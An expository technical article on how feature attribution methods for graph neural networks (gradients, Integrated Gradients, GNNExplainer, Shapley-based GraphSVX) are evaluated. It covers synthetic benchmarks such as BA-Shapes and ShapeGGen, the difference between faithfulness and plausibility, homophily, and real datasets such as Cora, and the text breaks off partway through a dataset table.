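# Evaluating feature attribution in graph neural networks on graphs with real node features

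## What a feature attribution on a graph claims, and what a test of it must show

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another, atoms that share a bond, or products that shoppers buy together. It keeps a list of numbers for each item, or node, and updates that list by combining it with the lists of the linked nodes. The output depends on both the nodes' attributes and their links, but it doesn't show which attributes mattered. A feature attribution method takes a trained network and one of its outputs and gives each node attribute a score, which is supposed to measure how much that attribute contributed to the output. These scores are hard to check because nobody can look up the correct ones for a trained network.

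### A graph as two matrices

The example here is Cora, a graph of machine-learning papers. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, list 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 words and seven subject classes for it. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper and one column per word, and an entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 otherwise. Each entry is a node feature. These are semantic features because a person can name the word and check that it is in the paper, which nobody can do with an identifier or a random number. The adjacency matrix $A$ holds the links, and its entry for two papers is 1 if either cites the other. A graph's edge definition is the rule by which the dataset links two nodes, which in Cora is that one paper cites the other.

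A GNN layer works by message passing. Each node sends a message computed from its current representation, each node then aggregates the messages of its neighbours, and finally it combines the aggregate with its own representation to get a new one. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) all of this fits in one line:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

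$H^{(l)}$ holds the representations of all nodes at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The learned weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ mixes the features within each paper. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ plus a link from every node to itself, so that a paper's own words stay in the sum. $\tilde D$ counts each node's links and scales the sum so that heavily cited papers don't dominate it. The function $\sigma$ is a non-linearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With two layers, a word in a paper two citations away can change the prediction.

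In node classification the network predicts a label for each node. Kipf and Welling gave their network the words and links of every paper, trained it on the labels of 20 papers per class, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. In graph classification the network predicts one label for the whole graph, so it first pools its node representations into a single vector. A common example is MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules with atoms as nodes, where the label is whether the molecule causes mutations in a bacterium.

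### How the methods arrive at a score

Write $f_c$ for the network's score for class $c$ at one paper, and $x_i$ for the entry of word $i$ in that paper.

The attribution that takes the least compute is the gradient, $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, also known as saliency. It measures how fast the class score changes as $x_i$ changes slightly. Words that the paper lacks can also get large gradients, so the scores measure sensitivity more than contribution. A worse problem is that the gradient can be zero for a feature that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from $x = 1$ onward, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only input gets no credit for the change.

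Input times gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial f_c / \partial x_i$, gives absent words a score of zero, and in a linear model it equals each word's contribution exactly. Where the model's output is flat, the gradient is zero, so even a word with value 2 scores 2 × 0 = 0. Researchers still use the method for comparison, as *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) does with its own node-feature scores.

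Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline value $x'_i$ stands for "feature absent" and is usually zero for word counts. In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the model's output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores always add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$.

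Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a division by adding further requirements, such as that two networks computing the same function get the same scores and that symmetric inputs get equal credit. They show that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line meets all the requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the axioms are a good reason to like the method but don't prove that its scores are right.

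Choosing a baseline is also harder on a graph than elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero. But if the baseline removes all of a paper's own words in a citation graph and keeps its neighbours, the network may still be quite confident about the class. The scores then divide up only the small difference between that output and the output with the words included.

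*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026), which presents a method for ranking features for a whole class, compared the more computationally demanding method with input times gradient. It used a keep-only score, which measures how well the network does with only the top-ranked features. On Cora, the difference was small with a GCN (0.775 against 0.756) but large with GIN, an architecture that has a deeper network inside each layer (0.718 against 0.405). On Wisconsin, a small graph of web pages, the GCN scores were identical. These are single training runs, so the sizes of the gaps are not very reliable, but the choice plainly matters more for some networks than for others.

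GNNExplainer takes a different route. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, search for a small subgraph $G_S$ and a feature mask $F$, a vector with one entry per feature, that together preserve the prediction:

$$\max_{G_S,\,F}\; H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S^F\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the predicted label $Y$, and $X_S^F$ stands for the features of the subgraph's nodes that the mask keeps. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant and the search tries to make the network as certain as possible using only those features. Ying and colleagues let mask entries take values between 0 and 1, adjust them by gradient descent, and add a penalty on their sum to keep the explanation short. They replace masked features with values drawn from the data rather than with zeros, because a feature can matter precisely when its value is near zero. The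 resulting mask values do not sum to a meaningful quantity, and they depend on the penalty. If two words carry the same evidence, keeping one is enough, and the penalty removes the other.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, treat both the features of the explained node and the other nodes as players. For features alone the score of feature $j$ is

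$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,F\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(F-|S|-1)!}{F!}\,\big(val(S\cup\{j\}) - val(S)\big)$$

where $F$ is now the number of features and $val(S)$ is the network's expected output with only the features in $S$ known, minus its average output. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when $j$ arrives, and average over all possible orders. With 1,433 words nobody can compute the sum, so Duval and Malliaros sample subsets, set the missing features to their dataset mean, and fit a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The derivation assumes that the network is linear and the features independent, neither of which is true of a GNN on text. Their fast version also samples feature subsets with all neighbours disconnected. Its feature scores therefore describe what the network does with the paper's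 words when the paper stands alone.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the input that limits it. Shapley values attribute ½ to each input, because the output is zero if either input is at its baseline. They call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective, and a benchmark that marks one of them wrong imposes such a preference on its users.

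### One node, a neighbourhood, or a class

"The importance of feature $i$ for this prediction" has one meaning on tabular data but at least two on a graph. Suppose a paper cites three others, and a simple network averages each word's 0/1 entry over the four papers and multiplies the result by a weight $w$. If the word "genetic" is absent from the paper but present in all three neighbours, it contributes $\tfrac{3}{4}w$ to the output. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, applied to the paper's own features, scores the word at 0 because the paper's own entry for it is zero. Both numbers are correct, since $\tfrac{3}{4}w$ measures the feature's contribution across the neighbourhood and 0 measures its contribution at one node.

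The methods differ on which of these they score, and papers that compare them don't always mention this. Duval and Malliaros mask features only at the explained node, and say they do so to avoid the overlap between node and feature effects in GNNExplainer. Ying and colleagues use a mask with one entry per word and apply it to every paper in the subgraph, so each entry scores a word across the neighbourhood. Gradient methods can do either. Integrating over the whole matrix $X$ gives a score for every word at every paper, and summing a column gives that word's score across the neighbourhood. Sahoo and Mishra integrate over only the explained paper's row and hold the neighbours' rows fixed. Their scores still reflect some message passing, because in a two-layer network a paper's words travel to its neighbours and back, but the neighbours' own words are not scored.

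The question can also be about a whole class, such as which words the network relies on when it labels papers "reinforcement learning". Sahoo and Mishra pick ten papers per class, chosen to be as different from one another as possible in the network's representation, compute Integrated Gradients for each, and average the absolute values. If one word scores +3 and another −2, the signed scores add up to 1, the change in the output, but the absolute scores add up to 5. Sahoo and Mishra remark that completeness carries over to the class average, which is true only if no score is negative. A word can also rank near the top of a class profile because it counts strongly against the class. Ying and colleagues also summarize classes, but they do so by aligning the subgraphs of many nodes into a typical one, which describes links rather than words.

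Graph classification has no explained node to begin with. Duval and Malliaros score a feature over all nodes in that case.

A test has to intervene on the same thing that the method scored. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) measures unfaithfulness by taking a node and slightly altered copies of it, zeroing out everything that the explanation marks as unimportant, and averaging the distance between the network's original and new predicted probabilities. For features, the measure zeroes only those of the explained node, not those of its neighbours. This suits an explanation of the node's own features, but not a neighbourhood mask. In the example above, the word "genetic" produced the output, but including it in the mask makes practically no difference to the score, because the explained paper never had the word.

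Agarwal and colleagues report that random explanations did as well as published methods on faithfulness, and sometimes better. The mismatch could explain part of this result where the published method masks features across a neighbourhood. It can't explain all of it, because the random baseline that did best picked edges.

### Faithful to the model, or convincing to a person

Sahoo and Mishra describe a network that classifies papers partly by author names that slipped into the text. Anyone who knows the field will doubt an attribution that ranks those names first and accept one that lists "reward" and "policy" for reinforcement learning, even though the second attribution is wrong about this network.

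Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They wrote about language models, but the distinction does not depend on text. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

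Plausibility is fairly easy to test by asking people to judge the explanations. Sahoo and Mishra had a language model turn their class rankings into 34 written rules, which annotators rated from 1 to 5. Mean accuracy ratings ran from 4.38 to 4.79, and over 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5. These ratings are decent evidence that the rules read well, but no evidence about the network. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

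They reject human-provided correct answers for a similar reason. If the network misclassifies a theory paper as a neural networks paper, a faithful attribution has to identify the words that led to the mistake, so it will score badly against an answer key based on what makes a paper "theory". Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf. The network uses the leaf, so a score that counts only attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly penalises a correct attribution.

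Graph benchmarks that plant a pattern in artificial data and check whether the method finds it are closer to this than they may seem. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) counts agreement with such a pattern as plausibility and reports it separately from faithfulness. It measures this agreement as the chance that a node in the pattern ranks above a node outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. On a GIN network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.88 on one synthetic dataset and 0.22 on another. The 0.22 could mean that the method misreported what the network did or that the network solved the task without the pattern, and the score cannot distinguish between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues had already run into this problem, and they turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors of the attribution method,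 errors of the model, and artefacts of altering the data.

A test of faithfulness has to work on the trained network itself. The usual way is to remove the top-ranked features, or keep only those, and see what happens to the output. Another is to arrange the training so that the experimenter knows one feature the network came to depend on, and then look for it in the ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg find that tests of this general kind rest on one or more of three assumptions:

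- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

Removal tests depend on the independence assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly do not endorse. The assumption seems especially doubtful on a citation graph, where the same word often appears in a paper and in several of its neighbours. Deleting one copy may change little because the others remain.

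More recent work has not solved this problem. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still describes distinguishing faithful graph explanations from merely plausible ones as an unsolved evaluation problem, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that different proxies for faithfulness can lead to different conclusions about language models. Jacovi and Goldberg advise assessing how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict. For graphs, this requires knowing what kind of graph a result came from.

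### Homophily

For this purpose, people most often report a graph's homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. In a graph of five papers, *a*, *b* and *c* are about theory, and *d* and *e* are about genetic algorithms. If the citations are *a–b*, *b–c*, *c–d* and *d–e*, every edge except *c–d* joins papers of the same class, so homophily is 0.75. If the citations are instead *a–d*, *b–d*, *b–e* and *c–e*, every edge joins papers of different classes, so homophily is 0. Graphs with low homophily are called heterophilic. In Sahoo and Mishra's list of datasets, Cora has a homophily of 0.81, while Texas, a graph of university web pages joined by hyperlinks, has 0.11.

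Kipf and Welling note that older methods assumed linked nodes probably share a label, and that this need not be true. This matters for attribution because a GNN layer combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. In the first version of the five-paper graph, *b*'s neighbours are all theory papers, and their words point to the same class as its own words. In the rewired version, two of the three papers in *b*'s average are about genetic algorithms. A network trained on such a graph can learn that theory papers are the ones whose neighbours mention "crossover". A faithful neighbourhood attribution would then rank "crossover" high for the class "theory", and most readers would think this was an error.

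## What synthetic graph benchmarks can and cannot test

In a synthetic benchmark, the evaluator generates the data and therefore knows why each node has its label. Usually, the evaluator attaches a small known pattern, called a planted motif, to a random graph so that the motif determines the labels. The motif is then the reference answer, the explanation treated as correct. In most of these benchmarks, the reference answer consists of links and the node features are uninformative, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a method ranks features correctly. A few benchmarks generate informative features, but most published feature scores on them are close to those of random guessing, and it is often unclear whether the methods or the benchmarks are the cause.

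### Planted motifs

The best-known example is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues built to test GNNExplainer. They start from a random graph of 300 nodes generated by the Barabási–Albert (BA) procedure, in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. They attach 80 "houses", each a square of four nodes with a fifth node as the roof, and then add one random link for every ten nodes. The resulting graph has 700 nodes in four classes: the top, middle and bottom of a house, and everything outside the houses. For a house node, the reference answer is the set of links in its house.

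Related benchmarks are built like BA-Shapes. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids instead. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, because a node's class depends on both its position in a house and which graph it belongs to.

Each method gives every link an importance weight, and the score measures how well the weights separate the motif's links from the others. On this score, GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average, and by 43.0% on Tree-Grid. Links are a sensible reference answer here because only position distinguishes the roof of a house motif from its floor. But the reference answer includes no features, so the score can't depend on how a method ranks them.

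Ying and colleagues show feature importances only as heatmaps, one for a molecule and one for a BA-Community node. They report that GNNExplainer identified the right feature for the BA-Community node and that gradients didn't. This result covers a single node, and they describe the features only as normally distributed, so readers can't check which feature should have ranked first.

Later comparisons kept the emphasis on links. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) ran twelve explanation methods on eight architectures and six datasets, including BA-Shapes. They left out scores for single features because these don't represent topology, which was their interest, and because most earlier comparisons had left them out too. For gradient methods, a study of this kind reduces the feature scores to one number per node, for instance the largest.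 That is a fair choice for studying topology, but it gives no evidence about which methods rank words well. *Graph Additive Models* (2026), for instance, still uses planted patterns.

### What a constant feature matrix leaves open

A GNN needs a feature matrix even when the dataset's designer has no features in mind. Common ways to fill it are to give every node the same vector, either all ones or ten entries of 0.1, or to give each node a one-hot code. The code can represent the node's degree, with a 1 in the column for its number of links and zeros elsewhere, or its identity, with a separate column for each node.

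Constant node features can be a deliberate choice. In *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, Li and Saúde (2020) built SynComp, a 65-node graph containing house motifs, and gave every node the same two constant features so that only the motif could determine the label. This is good experimental control for testing link explanations, but simple algebra shows that it makes the graph unusable for testing feature attribution.

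In a GCN layer the features enter only through the product $XW$. If every entry of $X$ equals the same constant $c$, then for node $i$ and hidden unit $k$

$$(XW)_{ik} = \sum_j x_{ij} W_{jk} = c \sum_j W_{jk}$$

With these constant features, the first layer's output depends on its weight matrix only through the column sums. Two networks with the same first-layer column sums and the same later layers therefore produce identical outputs for every node on any such graph.

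If a hidden unit has ten input features, all equal to 0.1, different weights can produce the same output. Weights of (10, 0, …, 0), (1, 1, …, 1) and (100, −90, 0, …, 0) all give 1.0. Input times gradient, or Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, gives the first network a score of 1.0 on one feature and zero on the other nine. It gives the second network 0.1 on every feature, and the third network 10 and −9 on the first two features and zero on the rest. Each attribution is correct for its own network. The reference answer is the same set of links in all three cases, so it can't be used to determine which feature ranking is right.

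Training doesn't settle the matter either. Write $\delta_{ik}$ for the derivative of the training loss $L$ with respect to $(XW)_{ik}$. The gradient for a single weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \sum_i x_{ij}\,\delta_{ik} = c\sum_i \delta_{ik}$$

and the right-hand side doesn't contain $j$. Every feature therefore gets the same update at every step. Without weight decay, the weights of two features stay exactly as far apart as they were at random initialisation, however long the training runs. If an attribution method ranks feature 3 above feature 7 on such a network, the difference comes from the random seed.

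Constant features cause a different problem for methods that remove features. GNNExplainer draws its replacement values from the data, where every value is 0.1, so masking a feature changes nothing and only the size penalty affects the feature mask. GraphSVX uses the dataset mean, also 0.1, so its feature scores should all be zero. Integrated Gradients, however, divides up a total of 1.0. These results are compatible because the methods compare the input with different baseline values, but a table comparing their feature scores would be meaningless.

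Constant features also limit which networks a tester can use. GraphSAGE, in the version that Longa and colleagues chose, averages the representations of a node's neighbours. GAT takes an attention-weighted average, with weights that sum to 1. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so if all nodes start out identical, they stay identical after every layer and the network can't detect a motif. A GCN doesn't have this problem because its scaled sum varies with the number of links.

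Longa and colleagues' training results fit this account. On their three graph-classification datasets without node features, GCN and GIN reached the 95% training accuracy the study required, but GraphSAGE and GAT never did. On a fourth dataset, where the nodes have colours, GraphSAGE and GAT both reached at least 99%. BA-Shapes fits less well. GAT missed 95% there too, but GraphSAGE reached 100%, which suggests that its inputs weren't constant.

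One-hot degree and one-hot identity make the feature columns differ, but neither helps much in testing feature attribution. Within a house, the middle nodes have three links and the others have two, so a network could classify many nodes correctly using the feature "has three links". An attribution that ranks this feature first might be right, but it would get no credit because the reference answer contains only links. With one-hot identity, each feature is 1 at a single node, so ranking features is the same as ranking nodes.

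### Doubts about the planted answer

Even for links, the network may not use the motif as the tester assumes. Faber, K. Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued this in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) summarise several of their objections in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*.

In a synthetic benchmark, more than one pattern can lead to the correct label, and a trained network may have learned only one of them. For example, a network could recognise the top of a house as a node with two links, both to nodes with three links. That rule doesn't use the link between the two bottom corners, so a faithful explanation would leave it out, but the benchmark would count the omission as an error.

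A network can also be a weak predictor that never learned the motif, in which case no faithful method could find it. Longa and colleagues therefore discard every network below 95% training accuracy. This threshold is sensible, but it doesn't help with the house example, where the network is accurate without using the whole motif.

Some reference answers are so easy to recover that a method can do it without using the network. Suppose a house is attached to the base graph by one of its bottom corners, and no random link connects to it. From the top of the house, the two middle nodes are one step away, the two bottom nodes are two steps away, and every other node in the graph is at least three steps away. A procedure that lists the four nodes nearest the top therefore returns the rest of the house exactly.

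These objections are stronger for features. A planted motif must be present for the label to make sense, but benchmarks that generate informative features usually generate several, and the network can rely on only some of them.

### Two features, then fifty

Li and Saúde's second synthetic dataset, SynNode, is the simplest of the feature tests. It is a 60-node graph whose labels don't depend on the links. Each node $u$ with label $y_u$ gets a random number $s_u$ and two features:

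$$x_{u,1} = s_u, \qquad x_{u,2} = s_u + 0.2\,(y_u + 1)$$

The reference answer is that the second feature matters and the first doesn't. Li and Saúde tested a feature mask in the style of GNNExplainer, a gradient method, and a method that replaces one feature at a time with values from the training data and records the drop in the predicted probability. On one example node, all three methods ranked the second feature highest in all ten repetitions.

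A score of 100% is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the reference answer is doubtful. Subtracting the first feature from the second gives $0.2\,(y_u+1)$, which identifies the label without error, so the network can use the first feature to remove the noise from the second. For example, a node with label 1 and $s_u = 0.1$ has features (0.1, 0.5), and a node with label 2 and $s_u = -0.1$ has features (−0.1, 0.5), so they differ only in the first feature. A network that had solved the task perfectly could weight the two features equally, with opposite signs, and a faithful attribution method would then fail the test. Drawing separate noise for the first feature would easily fix this, because that feature would then carry no information about the label or the second feature.

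Li and Saúde also apply a softmax to the importance scores and compare the result with the ideal vector (0, 1). The squared errors run from 0.17 to 0.30, but these are hard to interpret. Mask values and the replacement method's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax can't give the second feature more than 0.73, even when a method gives the ideal scores of 0 and 1.

*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adds 50 features to each of Ying and colleagues' four datasets. Forty are important, meaning their averages differ by 1 between classes, and the other ten have the same distribution in every class. A method's score is the share of important features among its top 40. Lin and colleagues compared gradients and GNNExplainer with their own method, GISST, which learns an importance probability for each feature while the network trains.

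| Method | BA-House | BA-Community | Tree-Cycle | Tree-Grid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.788 |
| GISST | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.825 |

Scores around 0.8 are about what guessing would get, because 40 of the 50 features are important and a random ranking therefore scores 0.80 on average. The lowest possible score is 0.75, since only ten features are unimportant and any choice of 40 must include at least 30 important ones. GISST's average of 0.825 corresponds to 33 correct features, compared with 32 for a random ranking. Four of the twelve scores are 0.75, which a random ranking would get about one time in twelve. On two datasets, GISST put all ten unimportant features in its top 40.

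The results do not show that the methods failed. On the two BA datasets the features have a standard deviation of 0.15, so a single important feature separates neighbouring classes almost perfectly and the other 39 are redundant. If a network relies on only five of them, a faithful method would rank those five first but need not rank the other 35 above the noise. If it ordered the remaining features at random, it would score about 0.81, and the benchmark couldn't distinguish it from random guessing.

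On the two tree datasets the standard deviation is 0.5, so a single feature gives the right class for only about 84% of nodes, and the network gains by combining many. GISST's better scores on those datasets fit this explanation, but the gradient method's 0.750 on Tree-Cycle does not. We can conclude little more from one number per method and dataset.

A deeper problem with the design is that the same 40 columns are the right answer for every node and every network. Someone could rank the columns by how much their averages differ between classes and score essentially 1.0 without training a network, while the best published score is 0.925. So a perfect score would show that a method finds columns that correlate with the label, but not that it finds the columns this particular network uses.

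### Infection and coloured houses

Faber and co-authors proposed benchmarks of their own, in which the network has to use both features and links. Longa and colleagues test a simplified version of one of them, the infection benchmark. It has 1,000 nodes with random directed links, and 50 of the nodes are infected. Each node has two features, one for "healthy" and one for "infected", and exactly one of them is 1. The label is 0 for an infected node, 1 for a node that an infection can reach in one or two steps, and 2 for the rest. (Faber's original has five classes, so the network must look further.)

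The reference answers are fairly careful. For label 0, the answer is the node itself. For label 1, it is a path from an infected node, and if there are several such paths, Longa and colleagues compare the method's output with each and keep the best match. This handles redundant evidence, which must come up often because a node has about 20 others within two steps upstream and one node in 20 is infected. For label 2, the answer is every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, because the network has to check them all before it can rule out an infection. Label 2 therefore tests whether a method can explain a prediction based on the absence of something, which few benchmarks do.

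As a test of feature attribution, however, the infection benchmark has a version of the constant-feature problem. The two features always add up to 1, so either can stand in for the other. Consider two small networks that detect an infected neighbour:

- The first gives the "infected" feature a weight of 1.
- The second gives the "healthy" feature a weight of −1 and adds a constant 1.

The two networks agree on every possible node. With a zero baseline, however, Integrated Gradients gives the infected neighbour a score of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, where each healthy neighbour scores −1 instead. Both results are faithful, but only the first matches the reference path. The mismatch comes from the baseline, which describes a node that is neither healthy nor infected and never occurs in the data.

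Longa and colleagues designed House-Color as a graph-classification task. They colour each node blue, green or red at random and attach one to three houses. One house is all one colour, green in graphs of the positive class and blue in the others. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients and scores nodes, did best on this dataset. On the three datasets without informative features, the best methods all scored links. Longa and colleagues attribute the difference to House-Color's meaningful features. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a high ranking on BA-Shapes isn't enough reason to choose a method for a graph with real features.

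### ShapeGGen

The most elaborate generator is ShapeGGen, which Agarwal and colleagues publish in GraphXAI, a library that also contains several real datasets. They designed ShapeGGen to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and co-authors describe, and it provides separate reference answers for nodes, links and features.

ShapeGGen first creates many small subgraphs, each grown around a motif such as a house, and connects them so that every node has at least one motif within its immediate neighbourhood. It then labels each node with the number of motifs in that neighbourhood, minus one. The standard dataset has 13,150 nodes in two classes, one for nodes near one house and the other for nodes near two.

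ShapeGGen generates the node features last, from the labels. Each node in the standard dataset has 11 features. Four are informative, meaning that their averages depend on the class, and the other seven are noise. The reference answer is a mask with a 1 for each informative feature and a 0 for each noise feature. Agarwal and colleagues measure an explanation's agreement with this mask by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features marked in both the explanation and the mask divided by the number marked in either.

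They also measure unfaithfulness with a keep-only test, as $1 - e^{-KL}$, where $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's original and new class probabilities. A value of 0 means that the prediction didn't change. For a GIN network the results were:

| Method | Agreement with the mask (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.281 | 0.016 |
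| Gradient | 0.306 | 0.015 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.240 | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.281 | 0.017 |

Only the plain gradient agreed with the mask more than a random ranking did, and only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues describe all the feature explanations as highly faithful. The scores are consistent with that, but the random ranking is just as faithful by the same measure. The measure does separate methods when they apply it to whole nodes instead of features. On the same dataset, random node explanations score 0.579 and the best method scores 0.254, where lower is better.

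If the prediction barely changes when a few features are kept at random and the rest are dropped, the network probably makes little use of the features, which would explain the near-zero values. The label is a count of nearby motifs, so a network can infer it from the links. The informative features are a weak signal by comparison, because the class averages sit on the corners of a cube of size 0.6, while the noise around them has a standard deviation of 1. If the network mostly does not use the features, an attribution method can agree with the mask only by chance.

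ShapeGGen generates node features from a label that the links already determine, so a network can predict the label from either the features or the links. The reference explanations mark both as correct for every node, whichever the network used. This is one of the pitfalls ShapeGGen was supposed to avoid. A tester could easily check how well each source predicts the label by training one network on the features alone and another with all features set to a constant, then measuring the accuracy of each.

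Agarwal and colleagues varied the share of informative features across three settings, from 8 in 11 to 4 in 21. The results differed little, though explanations tended to be slightly less faithful when informative features were scarce. This could be because the network barely uses those features, or because the explanation methods are equally poor in all three settings.

ShapeGGen applies its homophily setting after fixing the links and labels. The setting only adjusts the noise features, so that linked nodes of the same class have more or less similar feature vectors. The homophilic and heterophilic versions of the dataset therefore both have 46,472 links, with the same class sizes and the same share of links between nodes of the same class. Agarwal and colleagues report that explanations were 55.98% more faithful on the homophilic version, and they conclude that existing methods struggle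 with heterophilic graphs. But the result doesn't show how a method would do on a heterophilic graph like Texas.

The adjustment may also make the reference mask inaccurate. ShapeGGen has to fit the noise features to the labels to make same-class neighbours look alike, so those features may then carry some information about the class, even though the mask still marks them as noise.

### The case for generated features, and what they lack

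Synthetic data is still useful for testing feature attribution, mainly because an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, which is close to impossible with a real citation graph. Li and Saúde, for example, built two datasets: SynComp, where only the links can determine the label, and SynNode, where only the features can. They compared the explanations of nodes within a class with those of nodes in different classes. The important subgraphs were more alike within a class than between classes in SynComp, and the feature scores were in SynNode. A method that couldn't tell these two cases apart would have a serious flaw, and no real dataset could show it so clearly.

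Synthetic data is best suited to catching failures of this kind. If the label can be predicted only from one feature, an accurate network must be using that feature, and a method that ranks it low is wrong about the network. The designer has to make sure that no other feature can substitute for the decisive one and that the links don't reveal the label. SynNode would meet these conditions if its first feature had separate noise. The 50-feature datasets and ShapeGGen don't meet them.

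Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because generated features differ from real ones in ways that affect the methods. One difference is sparsity, since most papers in Cora contain only a small part of the vocabulary. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives every absent word a score of zero, so it only has to rank the words that are present.

Gaussian features are practically never zero, and a zero value doesn't mean the feature is absent. Suppose an important feature averages 0 in one class and 1 in the other. For nodes in the first class, its value is close to the zero baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives it almost no attribution, even though a value near zero identifies the class. This alone could make a method do badly on such data and well on Cora, or the reverse.

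Synthetic and real features also differ in their redundancy. In generated data, redundancy is uniform. Each of the 40 interchangeable features is as good as any other, and their noise is independent. Words overlap unevenly. Some are near-synonyms, some occur only together, and some are good evidence in one subfield and worthless in another. How a method divides credit among 40 interchangeable features is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat "reward" and "policy".

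Generated features also have no names, so readers can't use their knowledge of the subject to notice errors in a ranking. For example, Li and Saúde applied their three methods to PubMed, a real citation graph of 19,717 papers on diabetes with 500 word features, and combined the rankings into a list of ten keywords. The list includes "children", "type 1", "type 2", "insulindepend" and "iddm". They report that two diabetes experts confirmed that the keywords belong to the three classes, with "iddm" assigned to type 2 diabetes. But IDDM stands for insulin-dependent diabetes mellitus, an older name for type 1. The error may come from the experts, the write-up or the way the dataset shortens words, but a reader can notice it and look into it because the feature has a name.

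## Choosing real graphs by what their edges and features mean

Real graphs have properties such as sparse features and unevenly overlapping words, which generated graphs lack. But whoever compiled a real graph has already decided what counts as a link, which attributes to keep and whether to keep the attributes' names. A tester who picks a dataset for its size or popularity inherits those decisions.

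The table below groups commonly used graphs by how their edges are defined. The figures from Cora down to Actor come from Sahoo and Mishra, and those for the credit, bail and molecule graphs come from Agarwal and colleagues. Those for Graph-SST2 sentences come from Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The GitHub figures come from Rozemberczki, Allen and Sarkar (2021), who published the graph with *Multi-Scale Attributed Node Embedding*. For datasets made of many small graphs, the table gives averages per graph.

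| Graph | A link joins | Nodes | Links | Features | Classes | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | a paper and one it cites | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | same | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | same | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Coauthor-CS | authors of the same paper | 18,333 | 81,894 | 6,805 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Coauthor-Physics | same | 34,493 | 247,962 | 8,415 | 5 | 0.93 |
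| Amazon Computers | products that customers buy together | 13,752 | 245,861 | 767 | 10 | 0.78 |
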